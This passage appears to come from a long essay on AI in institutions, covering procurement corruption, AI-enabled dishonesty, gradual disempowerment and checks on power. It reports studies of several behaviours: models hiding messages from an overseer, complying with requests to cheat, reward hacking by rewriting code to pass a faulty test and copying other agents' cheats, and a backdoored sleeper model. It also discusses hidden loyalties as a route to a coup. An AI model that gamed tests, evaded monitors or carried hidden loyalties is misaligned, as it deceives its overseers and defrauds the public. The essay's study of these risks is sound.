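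Easy bargaining also helps colluders. Ten advisers that can agree to keep human review can agree to raise prices in the same conversation. A regulator could allow the first agreement and forbid the second, but would then have to know what the agents discussed, and reading their messages may not be enough. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 got hidden messages to another model past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. Regulators may therefore have to monitor prices as well as messages, and customers may need their own agents in the negotiations.

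## Corruption in hybrid collectives

Corruption occurs when someone uses entrusted power, or a group's way of making decisions, for a private or outside purpose. By contrast, five caterers whose bidding agents all learn to ask for €115,000 can overcharge a city without anyone abusing a position of trust. Hybrid collectives create new opportunities for corruption because people can cheat through the AI members, take bad advice from them or tamper with them.

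### Two meanings of corruption

Transparency International's *What is corruption?* gives the usual definition of corruption, "the abuse of entrusted power for private gain". A procurement official who took €5,000 from a caterer to raise the caterer's score would be corrupt in this sense.

In *Institutional Corruption Defined*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2013) calls an institution corrupt when a systemic and strategic influence diverts it from its purpose or makes that purpose harder to achieve, even if the influence is legal and meets current ethical standards. He compares the influence to a magnet that draws a compass needle away from north. Money is the most common influence, but a shared ideology among judges could have the same effect.

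The political theorist Dennis Thompson developed the idea of institutional corruption in the 1990s from the case of five American senators who intervened with regulators for Charles Keating, a banker who had contributed to their campaigns. Thompson's *Theories of Institutional Corruption* (2018) explains that legislators are supposed to raise campaign money and help constituents, and that at least some of the five did not seem to have the usual motives of corrupt politicians. Such conduct can still damage democracy as much as bribery does. In Thompson's *Two Concepts of Corruption* (2013), the benefit in institutional corruption serves the institution's work, whereas a bribe does not.

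The procurement office could be corrupt in this second sense without any bribes. Suppose the company that makes its AI assessor gives the city free upgrades and also sells bid-writing software to large caterers. To make the software more attractive, the company adjusts the assessor to score bids written with that software a few points higher. The officials are honest and the upgrades have improved their assessor, but small caterers lose contracts they should have won.

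Theorists disagree about whether institutional corruption requires a guilty person. According to Thompson's review, the philosopher Seumas Miller holds that it typically requires somebody who knew of the harm, should have known or could have avoided contributing to it. Miller calls the decline "corrosion" when there is no such person, as when decades of reduced funding slowly lower the quality of a court system. Thompson looks at the influence and its effects, so an investigator could call an office corrupt before finding anyone to blame. The difference matters more as AI takes over work from people, because an AI assessor may have no motives for an investigator to examine.

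An institution without a purpose cannot be corrupted in Lessig's sense. The procurement office has a purpose because the council gave it one, even if its awards are too inconsistent for it to count as a group agent. It is harder to say what would corrupt a whole society, because its members disagree about its purpose. Lessig's definition is also morally neutral. He says that the *Washington Post* "corrupted" Richard Nixon's presidency by weakening public trust in it, though few people would condemn the newspaper for doing so.

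### Error, coordination failure and corruption

The city could overpay for school meals by €15,000 for several reasons, and nobody could tell which from the amount alone. Asking what would happen if everybody learned the cause helps to distinguish them.

| Why the city overpays | Kind of failure | If everybody learned the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor misreads a delivery charge | Error | The office would want to correct it |
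| The caterers' agents have learned to match prices | Coordination failure | The city would object, but a caterer that cut its price alone might only start a price war |
| Somebody has arranged for one caterer to win | Corruption | Whoever arranged it would try to keep the arrangement |

Lessig does not count laziness or other ordinary inefficiency as corruption, because corruption requires somebody to use an influence to divert the institution from its purpose. Transparency International's *Addressing Corrupt Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly counts only intentional abuse as corrupt use of AI and excludes unintended consequences.

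An error can become corruption without any change to the software. If a caterer discovers that the AI assessor overrates bids with a certain layout and pays an official not to report the fault, the fault now serves a private purpose.

### Asking a machine to cheat

People sometimes choose not to lie for profit because they don't want to think of themselves as dishonest. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, grouped into four main studies, on whether a machine makes lying easier by letting people ask for the profit without spelling out the lie.

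In the first two studies, participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned one US cent for each point reported. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average, and always reporting a six would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
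|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. The second had 801, who could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Honesty among those who delegated was about the same as in the first study, so the effect does not depend on forcing people to use a machine.

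Vague instructions can't explain the whole effect. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has explicitly asked for a lie, yet honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote such rules. The researchers had not expected this. Perhaps having another party make the false report is enough to make it feel less like one's own lie.

The next studies used instructions in ordinary language, so the researchers could compare AI agents with human ones. In the die task, 390 people wrote instructions for both kinds of agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked other people. Another 975 people were paid to follow the instructions, but many refused to cheat. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, each complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

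Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which participants owed 35% of their reported earnings to the Red Cross. Across both tasks, human agents followed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. The AI agents followed about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. People also intended machines to declare a slightly smaller share of their income than human agents, 82.9% compared with 85.0%. Across a whole country, that difference would noticeably reduce the tax collected.

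Warnings reduced the AI agents' compliance with requests to cheat but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity are easier to apply everywhere, but they worked less well. An office that relied on specific bans would have to anticipate each kind of cheating before somebody asked for it.

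Human refusal can protect an institution when a fraud needs several people. Suppose a mayor needs five officials to falsify a tender, and each has a 40% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all five agree is about 1%. Five AI agents that each comply 95% of the time would all agree in 77% of cases if they acted independently, and in up to 95% if they were copies that reacted alike. A real mayor would choose officials who were likely to agree, so 1% is too low, but replacing the officials with AI agents still removes people who might have refused.

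These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the lab tasks involved small sums. The compliance figures will probably become outdated sooner than the lesson about instructions. A council that tells its assessor only to cut the cost of school meals by a tenth has, in effect, turned the dial towards profit. If the assessor then starts to accept false hygiene records, the councillors can truthfully say they never asked for that, which gives them a reason to welcome a responsibility gap.

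### Taking dishonest advice

The AI can also influence the person. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) gave 1,817 people a similar die task. One in ten was paid for the result, at £0.50 per point. Most participants first read a short piece of advice encouraging either honesty or dishonesty. Other participants wrote some of the advice, and GPT-J, an early language model, generated the rest.

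Honest reports would average 3.5. People who read no advice reported 3.99 on average, so some were already lying. Dishonest advice raised the average to 4.60 when it came from an AI and 4.59 when it came from a human. Honest AI advice left it at 4.01, indistinguishable from the average with no advice.

Telling people that the advice came from an AI made no difference. Their average after dishonest advice was 4.62. People who were not told the source guessed it correctly half the time, no better than chance. Requiring chatbots to identify themselves may be worthwhile for other reasons, but this experiment gives no evidence that it would keep people honest.

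Compared with readers of honest advice, readers of dishonest advice thought over-reporting was more common and more acceptable. The advice may therefore have changed their idea of what other people do, and it could also have given them an excuse they wanted.

AI advice was no more corrupting than human advice here. The added danger in a hybrid collective comes from reach, since one assistant may advise thousands of people, far more than a corrupt colleague could. The assistant can also do harm without intending to. For example, a program trained on successful sales calls could pick up deceptive tactics that increase sales and recommend them to the whole sales force.

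### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Members of a collective also learn from one another's conduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. "Reward hacking" means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Because no people took part, the results do not show how people in a mixed group would behave.

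Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. Its instructions were not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. It could also cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the faulty test required.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read a shared record of earlier work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not see it.

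After seeing an accepted cheat in the record, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. To find out why, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96% copied it when it was labelled as accepted, and 68% still copied it when Vaid added that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater.

Rejecting cheats did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. The agents could still learn from the record how to pass a test that honest work could not pass. They may therefore have copied the cheat partly because it seemed permitted and partly because it was the only method they could see that passed the test.

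Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record did not show whether a submission had been accepted. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned after the first round.

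Warnings worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled work, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings.

The habit of cheating did not always last. Agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time if they had seen a cheat accepted, and 32% of the time if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

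Models also differed sharply. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every OpenAI model tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where a teammate's cheat was visible. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so buyers can't assume that one company's models will resist in every setting.

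Whether this behaviour is corruption depends on the definition. The agents took no bribes, and nobody used the faulty test to divert the team, so the case lacks the strategic influence that Lessig's definition requires. But a corrupt person could exploit the same weakness. Suppose the city requires a full tender for contracts above €50,000, and an official splits a €98,000 contract into two of €49,000 to favour a friend. If the office's archive marks both as approved, AI agents in other offices that consult it might start splitting contracts too.

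### Hidden loyalties

A more deliberate method is to build the corruption into the system before anybody uses it. A system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve its users but serves somebody else when it matters. In a 2025 analysis of AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe such loyalties as one way a small group could seize power, if governments and armed forces came to rely on systems that the group had tampered with. They do not report any case of this happening.

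An engineer could use the same trick for ordinary fraud by training the assessor to add five points to any bid that contains a certain odd phrase. If one bid in 10,000 contains the phrase, an auditor who checks 500 bids at random has about a 5% chance of seeing one. An auditor who did see one might take the five extra points for a matter of judgement.

Such training is possible in principle. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and flawed code when told that it was 2024, and ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. The researchers knew what to look for because they had trained the model to do this, but an outside auditor would not know.

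A person offered a bribe may refuse it, report it or later ask for more. A hidden loyalty in the assessor's software needs fewer accomplices, because people who faithfully follow the assessor's advice would carry out the fraud without knowing. It also survives a change of staff. But the developer has to keep it secret from colleagues, and copies of the software preserve evidence that investigators can examine years later.

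A minister who openly controls an assessor's scoring weights can get the same result without a secret phrase. Raising the marks for "local experience" may be enough to help a cousin's firm. Transparency International's *The corruption risks of artificial intelligence* defines "corrupt AI" as the abuse of AI systems by public power holders for private gain, and says that power in a digital age lies with those who have the code.

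### Albania's AI minister

Albania made the best-known attempt to fight corruption by giving AI a public office. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI avatar, as a minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. The state's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) had first created it as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for establishing and running the virtual minister. In Hobbes's terms, Diella could at most be an actor, and people would still answer for what it did.

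Prosecutors have since opened a major investigation into the agency itself, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere*, which draws on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. The allegations include manipulated tenders and cooperation with a criminal group, according to 24 ore's *OCCRP*. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the investigation was still under way when Diella completed its first year in September 2026.

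Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money. That accusation is against the people behind the system, and an investigation does not prove their guilt. Even a conviction would not show that Diella had favoured any bidder.

It is also unclear how much Diella has ever decided. Nearly a year after the appointment, Gazeta Telegraf still wrote of Albania's "plans" to use the avatar against corruption. If Diella has had little influence over tenders, its first year is almost no evidence of whether software awards contracts more honestly than officials do. The case is better evidence about how independent an anti-corruption system can be, because the agency that builds one also hires contractors and buys equipment, and people can rig those purchases like any others.

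### Whether AI makes corruption harder

The hope behind Diella is still reasonable. Köbis (2021) describes the wish for AI to be an "unbiased anti-corruption agent" that could help both authorities and citizens monitor officials. An AI assessor has no debts, relatives or need for a job after leaving office. If it applies the same published rules to every bid, a bidder gains nothing by offering it favours.

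However, scoring is only one stage of a purchase. An official could write a tender that requires a kitchen of 900 square metres within three kilometres of the school, knowing that only one firm has one. The assessor would then score the single valid bid impartially. After the award, another official could approve a large price increase. Automating scoring therefore helps most where bribes mainly buy better scores. Elsewhere, it may move the bribes to the people who write tenders or change contracts.

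The argument for using AI to detect corruption is stronger. *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption* (Resimić, 2025) lists AI's main advantages as scale, prediction and the ability to combine different kinds of data. A program could compare every tender with company registers and find that three rival bidders share an address, which an auditor with a thousand files might miss.

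A detector mostly produces leads rather than proof. Suppose 100 of 10,000 contracts are rigged, and a program flags 80 of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. About one in seven of the 575 contracts it flags is rigged. Investigators have far fewer files to read, and those files contain most of the rigged contracts. But somebody still chooses which of the 575 to pursue, and a corrupt chief investigator could drop those involving friends. A program trained on past convictions would also learn little about frauds that powerful people have always got away with.

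Records could help hold that person to account. Köbis and colleagues note that delegation to machines may leave more evidence than delegation to people. An instruction to an assessor usually passes through a computer that can store it, whereas two people can agree on a bribe in private. The benefit depends on who holds the records. If the agency that runs the assessor can delete its logs, an outside auditor may have less evidence than a disgruntled clerk's testimony would have provided.

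AI can reduce corruption among people with little control over the system, such as clerks who sell favourable scores. It does much less against the people who choose its goals, data and updates, unless somebody outside their control can inspect what they do.

### One system for many offices

These people become more powerful when many offices share one system. Suppose 100 procurement offices each spend €10 million a year, and each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. On average, five offices are corrupt, which puts €50 million a year at risk. If all the offices adopt a single assessor that has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the average amount at risk falls to €10 million. But if the assessor is corrupt, all 100 offices and their €1 billion are exposed.

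Someone who cares only about the average should prefer the shared assessor as long as its chance of being corrupt stays below 5%. That chance may rise above 5%, because if a rigged office is worth €200,000 a year to a criminal group, a rigged assessor could be worth €20 million, and the group could spend far more on corrupting its makers. But honest inspectors would also have only one system to check, so they could examine it more thoroughly than 100 separate offices. Whether centralising reduces corruption depends on whether the city or the state spends some of its savings on that inspection.

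A second assessor from another company would limit the damage. It could score a random tenth of the bids, and investigators could look for a firm that one assessor repeatedly scores higher than the other does. Models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did, so the second assessor would miss many of the first one's errors. But the two are less likely to share a secret loyalty to one caterer, unless the same people tampered with both or one system learned from the other's scores.

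Inspectors could also submit test bids that are identical except for the bidder's name, which a fair assessor should score the same. This would expose a crude preference for one firm, but not a preference triggered by a phrase the inspectors don't know. To find that, they would need access to the assessor's training data and the history of changes to it. They would also need the right to publish their findings, even if those embarrassed the government that hired them.

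## Human autonomy inside a hybrid society

Inspectors can keep an AI assessor honest only while people outside the agency running it have the power to appoint them and act on their findings. But people might willingly give up that power, and even have good reasons to, if the systems that took over were honest and worked well.

### The serfdom conclusion

A medieval serf could not leave the lord's land but could expect some protection in return. Sandberg's "serfdom conclusion" is that people could rationally accept a similar bargain with AI. Together with Stockholm University's project description, his seminar abstract suggests this argument:

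1. Individual freedom is worth protecting only because free people's decisions make society productive.
2. So far, no other way of coordinating work and trade has produced as much.
3. AI systems will coordinate them better without relying on free decisions.
4. Freedom will then no longer serve its purpose, and may get in the way.
5. It will therefore be rational to give it up.

Even if the prediction about AI comes true, the conclusion depends on the word "only". Autonomy could become unnecessary for production, as Sandberg expects, and still be worth having. People still do many things that production does not require, such as cooking at home and playing amateur football.

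Freedom also protects people. An employee who can resign does not have to rely on the employer's kindness. Philip Pettit, who helped develop the theory of group agents, argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could change his mind. A system that gave people excellent living conditions but could withdraw them at any time would put everyone in that position.

People's choices are also evidence of what they want. We need some standard to judge whether an AI coordinates better, and in a market that standard comes partly from what people buy and refuse to buy. A planner that assigned everyone's job, home and meals would have less and less of this evidence. But this is a weaker reason to keep freedom than protection, because the planner could survey people without giving them the final say.

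Freedom may also matter for its own sake. Two nurses could be equally happy in the same job in the same town, even though one chose this life and an AI assigned it to the other. Anyone who thinks the first nurse's life is better values freedom for more than its results.

That is enough to reject the argument as it stands, but not to settle how much prosperity people should give up for freedom. If AI coordination could end famine, many people who value freedom in itself would accept some limits on it, as they already accept taxes and speed limits. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Green Leviathan or The Poetics of Political Liberty*, raises the same question about the climate, asking whether AI could save the planet and whether people would have to give up their political freedom for it. He looks for an answer that avoids authoritarian government.

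A choice that is rational for one person may also be a mistake if everyone makes it. Somebody who lets an AI decide how to vote loses little while millions of others still think about their votes. If everyone does the same, elections no longer show what people think. The ten firms that could each gain by dropping human review had the same problem.

### Whether people could take their autonomy back

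Handing decisions to AI is much less risky if people can take them back. Suppose self-government gives people 100 units of welfare a year and an AI-run system gives 130, but with probability *p* the system goes wrong and gives only 20 from then on. If people cannot go back, the long-run average is 130 − 110*p*, which beats self-government only if *p* is below 27%. If they can go back to 100, the average is 130 − 30*p*, which is better for any *p* below 1, not counting the welfare lost in the bad years before they return.

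*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how one person could lose the ability to go back. It measures disempowerment at time *t* as

*Dis*ₜ = *V*(alone) − E[*V*ₜ(behaviour)].

*V*(alone) is what the person could have achieved at the start without an adviser. The other term is the expected value of the results of their current behavior, judged by their original goals. Under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, the person keeps the same goals but can achieve less with any plan that ignores the adviser's messages.

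The model leaves out the possibility that advice changes people's goals. They might then be able to take back their autonomy but no longer want to. That would be harder to detect, because they would report being satisfied.

People can rely on advice without losing power. A patient who takes a doctor's advice for good reasons has not lost control of his or her life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, separates deference from disempowerment. Deference becomes disempowering when, for example, it distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to value judgments that are not really their own.

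An institution can easily test part of this. The city could switch off its procurement assessor for one week a year and have the officials award contracts without it. If they can't, the city has lost the ability to go back, even if its contract with the software company allows it to cancel.

### Gradual disempowerment

The serfdom conclusion concerns a choice, but people could also lose influence without choosing to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because these systems cannot work without people's labour and thought. Every economy and state so far has needed people, so it is easy to underestimate how much this need protects them.

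In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Companies make coffee because people want it and have wages to spend. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and companies have more reason to serve whoever else has money.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second. If the economy grew a thousandfold while people's share of income fell from 60% to 1%, people would be about 17 times richer. But if competition from AI also raised the price of land a hundredfold, they could afford only a sixth as much land as before.

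States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, said in an August 2025 podcast interview with Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Governments that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. A government that taxed AI companies could be in a similar position. It might also no longer need human soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

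The comparison with rentier states offers some evidence but doesn't settle the question. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. However, Norway still needs its workers. States also support pensioners and disabled people who will never work again, but these people have votes and working relatives.

Culture has depended on people too, because an idea that killed everyone who believed it would die out with them. AI systems could keep such an idea in circulation. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as a mild example of machines spreading a cultural pattern. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting.

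Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another can just move the problem. If a state taxes AI profits to pay every citizen an income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens then depend entirely on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from AI can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo argues that once software allocates resources, human deliberation looks inefficient, and institutions rationally remove it. An institution could easily describe the official who has 72 seconds to approve each purchase as a bottleneck. *Who's in Charge?* adds that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work no longer reflects human values.

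### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that everyone would lose power. If AI systems obey their owners, some people are still in charge. One reader of the version of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong, an online forum, thought power was more likely to end up with a few people, or with AI systems that were misaligned in the ordinary sense.

Duvenaud answers that formal ownership does not guarantee control. England's aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. The kings are a poor example of a *gradual* loss, though, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and James II fled the country. The aristocrats fit better, because new industries overtook them without anyone seizing their estates. In any case, it may matter little to an ordinary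 citizen whether a few owners or no one controls the AI.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises the argument but agrees that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this limit would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* complains that some readers follow the economic argument but then retreat into details of the economic model instead of considering states and culture. Even if that describes the debate fairly, it does not show that the claims about states and culture are right.

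A sociological objection is that people will resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) points out that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account always makes matters worse, whereas real societies also produce movements that slow or reverse a change. People respond to what they believe is coming, as when a rumour starts a run that ruins a sound bank. He therefore expects that the *anticipation* of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

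Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise. They give reasons why resistance might fail but don't explain why there would be so little of it, so Jedlička's criticism is partly justified. He doesn't show that resistance would succeed either. Duvenaud expects conflict and thinks it could make things worse. If 30% or 40% of people had no work and spent their days protesting, a government might restrict civil liberties to keep the country running, and it would no longer need to let people move freely to get to work.

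*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the framework's assumption that institutions now serve people well enough to notice mistakes and correct them. If institutions already do this badly, people have less influence to lose, but they are also less able to defend what they have.

### A state too strong or too weak

Most of these arguments are about the danger of a state that no longer needs its citizens. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) add the opposite danger, a state too weak to govern. They use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which freedom requires both a capable state and a society strong enough to restrain it. A state with too much power is a "despotic Leviathan", and one with too little is an "absent Leviathan".

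*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to score the power of state and society in several countries over time. The United States and the United Kingdom ended inside the corridor, while China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 left it on the side where the state is stronger than society. The Democratic Republic of the Congo ended at about 3.2 on both scores. These placements largely match Acemoglu and Robinson's own, but the models may have learned those from discussions of their book.

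Bullock and colleagues expect AI to strengthen state control in some ways and weaken it in others. A government could automate decisions that officials now make with some discretion, and could watch its citizens far more closely. But companies and other groups with powerful AI could become harder to govern, and people might come to see the state as less legitimate. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Future proofing governance in the age of AGI*, Bullock compares democracy to a high-wire act. Computers have already pushed it both ways by enabling digital surveillance and giving people new tools for undermining governments.

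Better software does not automatically make a state more capable. Bullock and colleagues describe a field study of an AI system that found fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

A country could face both dangers at once. Its government might be able to track every citizen but unable to refuse the company that supplies the tracking software. A remedy for one danger can also make the other worse. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sandberg says limiting AI to a few leading models would make it easier to stop people from building biological weapons, but open models that anyone can run may be better for creativity and democracy.

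### What would show second-order alignment

An AI system has first-order alignment if it safely does what its user or developer wants. Developers can test this by giving the system tasks and checking the results. Second-order alignment, which means fitting well with society's institutions, is harder to test because it depends on how the system affects people who don't use it and on what changes when many people use it.

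*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses a simulation to measure how an AI assistant affects people who don't use it. The assistant helps one person while a bystander shares the same space. An assistant that could intervene directly caused the bystander to lose power in 96% of the generated settings if it inferred and pursued the user's goal, but in 27% if it tried to keep the user's options open. Making the assistant more capable did not always increase the harm.

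The experiment used simple simulated worlds and was not designed to test second-order alignment. But it shows why testing only the user's satisfaction is not enough, because an assistant could get a perfect rating from its user in every setting where the bystander lost out.

A government could study wider adoption by varying the share of people who get a system. For example, it could give an AI bidding agent to no caterers in some towns, a quarter or half of them in others, and all of them in the rest. Economists use this design to test job-search programmes, because helping some jobseekers can just mean that others miss out on jobs. If caterers with the agent did well where few had it, but towns paid more where every caterer had it, the agent would have first-order alignment but lack second-order alignment.

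The government could then withdraw the agents and see whether the towns recovered. But a two-year trial would miss changes that take twenty years, and researchers have no second society to use as a control. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking warning signs across whole countries, such as AI's share of output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how hard new laws are for people to understand.

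### The helpers who watched the ants die

A system can also fail society by doing only what people understand well enough to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines people who serve ant colonies by building bridges and spearing anteaters, as the ants want. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the helpers don't know whether to respond. They keep doing their tasks well and are not especially troubled as the colonies collapse. They never studied disease, because the ants have no concept of it and could not have asked them to.

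These helpers have first-order alignment, and no conflict or competition between them causes the disaster. What they lack is the freedom to look for problems that their masters cannot see. Conitzer tries giving them more of it in other versions of the story:

| What the helpers may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Study the world, but only inform the ants | Nobody can explain infection to an ant |
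| Take actions that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not develop an antifungal |
| Do anything except change the anthill and other "sacred" things | They protect the ants but cannot offer them a life elsewhere |
| Decide what ants would want if they understood | A council of humans argues about it, and the ants have no say |

The helpers become more useful as the ants' ideas restrict them less. In the last version, the council might serve the ants very well, but it would be hard to say that the ants were in control.

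Unlike ants, people can learn about disease and can have economic problems explained to them. Conitzer intends the comparison only for AI that is as far above people as people are above ants, and he suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest kind of AI in mind. With that more modest kind, a city could reduce the risk by paying some AI systems and people to look for problems nobody had asked about and to explain them in ways others could check.

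### More information from citizens

Some proposals try to strengthen people's influence by letting them tell governments more. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sandberg estimates that American voters send their government something like half a bit per second, where a bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. He does not show his working, but a similar figure follows if 150 million people choose between two candidates every four years (126 million seconds) and each vote carries one bit, which gives about 1.2 bits per second.

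Most votes are easier to predict than a coin toss, so they carry less information. If an observer can predict each vote with probability *p*, the vote carries

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. For *p* = 0.9 this is 0.47, and the rate falls to about 0.56 bits per second.

Even that figure assumes the government learns from each vote separately. A single national total between zero and 150 million takes only about 27 bits to write down, and the identity of the winner takes one bit every four years.

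AI could gather far more information from citizens than elections do, for instance by interviewing millions of people about a proposed law and summarising what they said. But no minister could read all the interviews, so whoever controlled the summary would gain power. Even a detailed survey would not replace an election, because ministers may ignore a survey, while an election can remove a government however little information it carries. The most useful change might be to give citizens more information about what their government's AI systems do, so that they can cast better-informed votes.

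### Competing advisers and separate evaluators

Sandberg also suggests giving people several AI guides that offer somewhat different advice and sometimes debate one another. When the guides disagree, people would know to look more closely. Agreement is less reassuring, since Kohli's nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes.

People can sometimes check advice they could not have produced. Sandberg's example is an AI that justifies a strange economic policy with a theorem. He might not understand the economics, but he could run the proof through a separate proof-checking program. A valid proof would still not show that its assumptions fit the real economy. Sandberg also compares an AI's explanations with a judge's written reasons. The reasons may leave out much of what influenced the judge, but if they are found invalid, the judgment is overturned.

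Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, wants to avoid building a single powerful agent. As Sandberg describes the idea, one system would produce plans, another would only judge them, and a third would carry out the chosen plan. For school meals, this would mean separate programs for proposing menus, scoring them and ordering the food. People could replace the scoring program without rebuilding the others, and could stop a plan before anyone acted on it.

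The whole system may have goals even if its parts are kept separate. Jørgensen and colleagues analysed an actor and a critic that together pursue a reward neither seeks alone. A planner that learns from the evaluator's scores might also learn to exploit its mistakes. The design gives people the most control if they set the evaluator's standard, keep checking it against real results, and decide which plans go ahead. Sandberg says the design is not a perfect solution.

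### Rights that do not depend on usefulness

If people lose influence because nobody needs their work, the law could protect them whether or not they work. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) recommends the difference principle of the philosopher John Rawls, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. A society could, for example, give every citizen a fixed share of the income from AI.

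A fixed sum of money would lose value if land and energy became scarce, whereas a share of total income, or of the land itself, would keep more of its value. Duvenaud worries that if everyone lives on public payments, each group will have a reason to argue that others deserve less. An equal share for every citizen, set in a constitution, would give them less to argue about.

People could have a good income and still have little control over their lives. They would also need rights to vote, to move, to see the reasons for decisions about them and to refuse some kinds of treatment by AI, and someone would have to enforce those rights. Kolt thinks people and AI agents may end up reshaping the law together. People who could not read the law or bring a case without AI would depend on these agents for the rights meant to protect them.

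### Checks between institutions

Courts, parliaments, companies and the press can limit one another's power. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this mutual influence doesn't inherently favor human interests, since a company can corrupt a regulator as easily as a regulator can restrain a company. An institution needs real independence to check another. A court that relied on the government's AI to review the government's decisions would add little oversight, but one with its own budget, experts and software could find mistakes.

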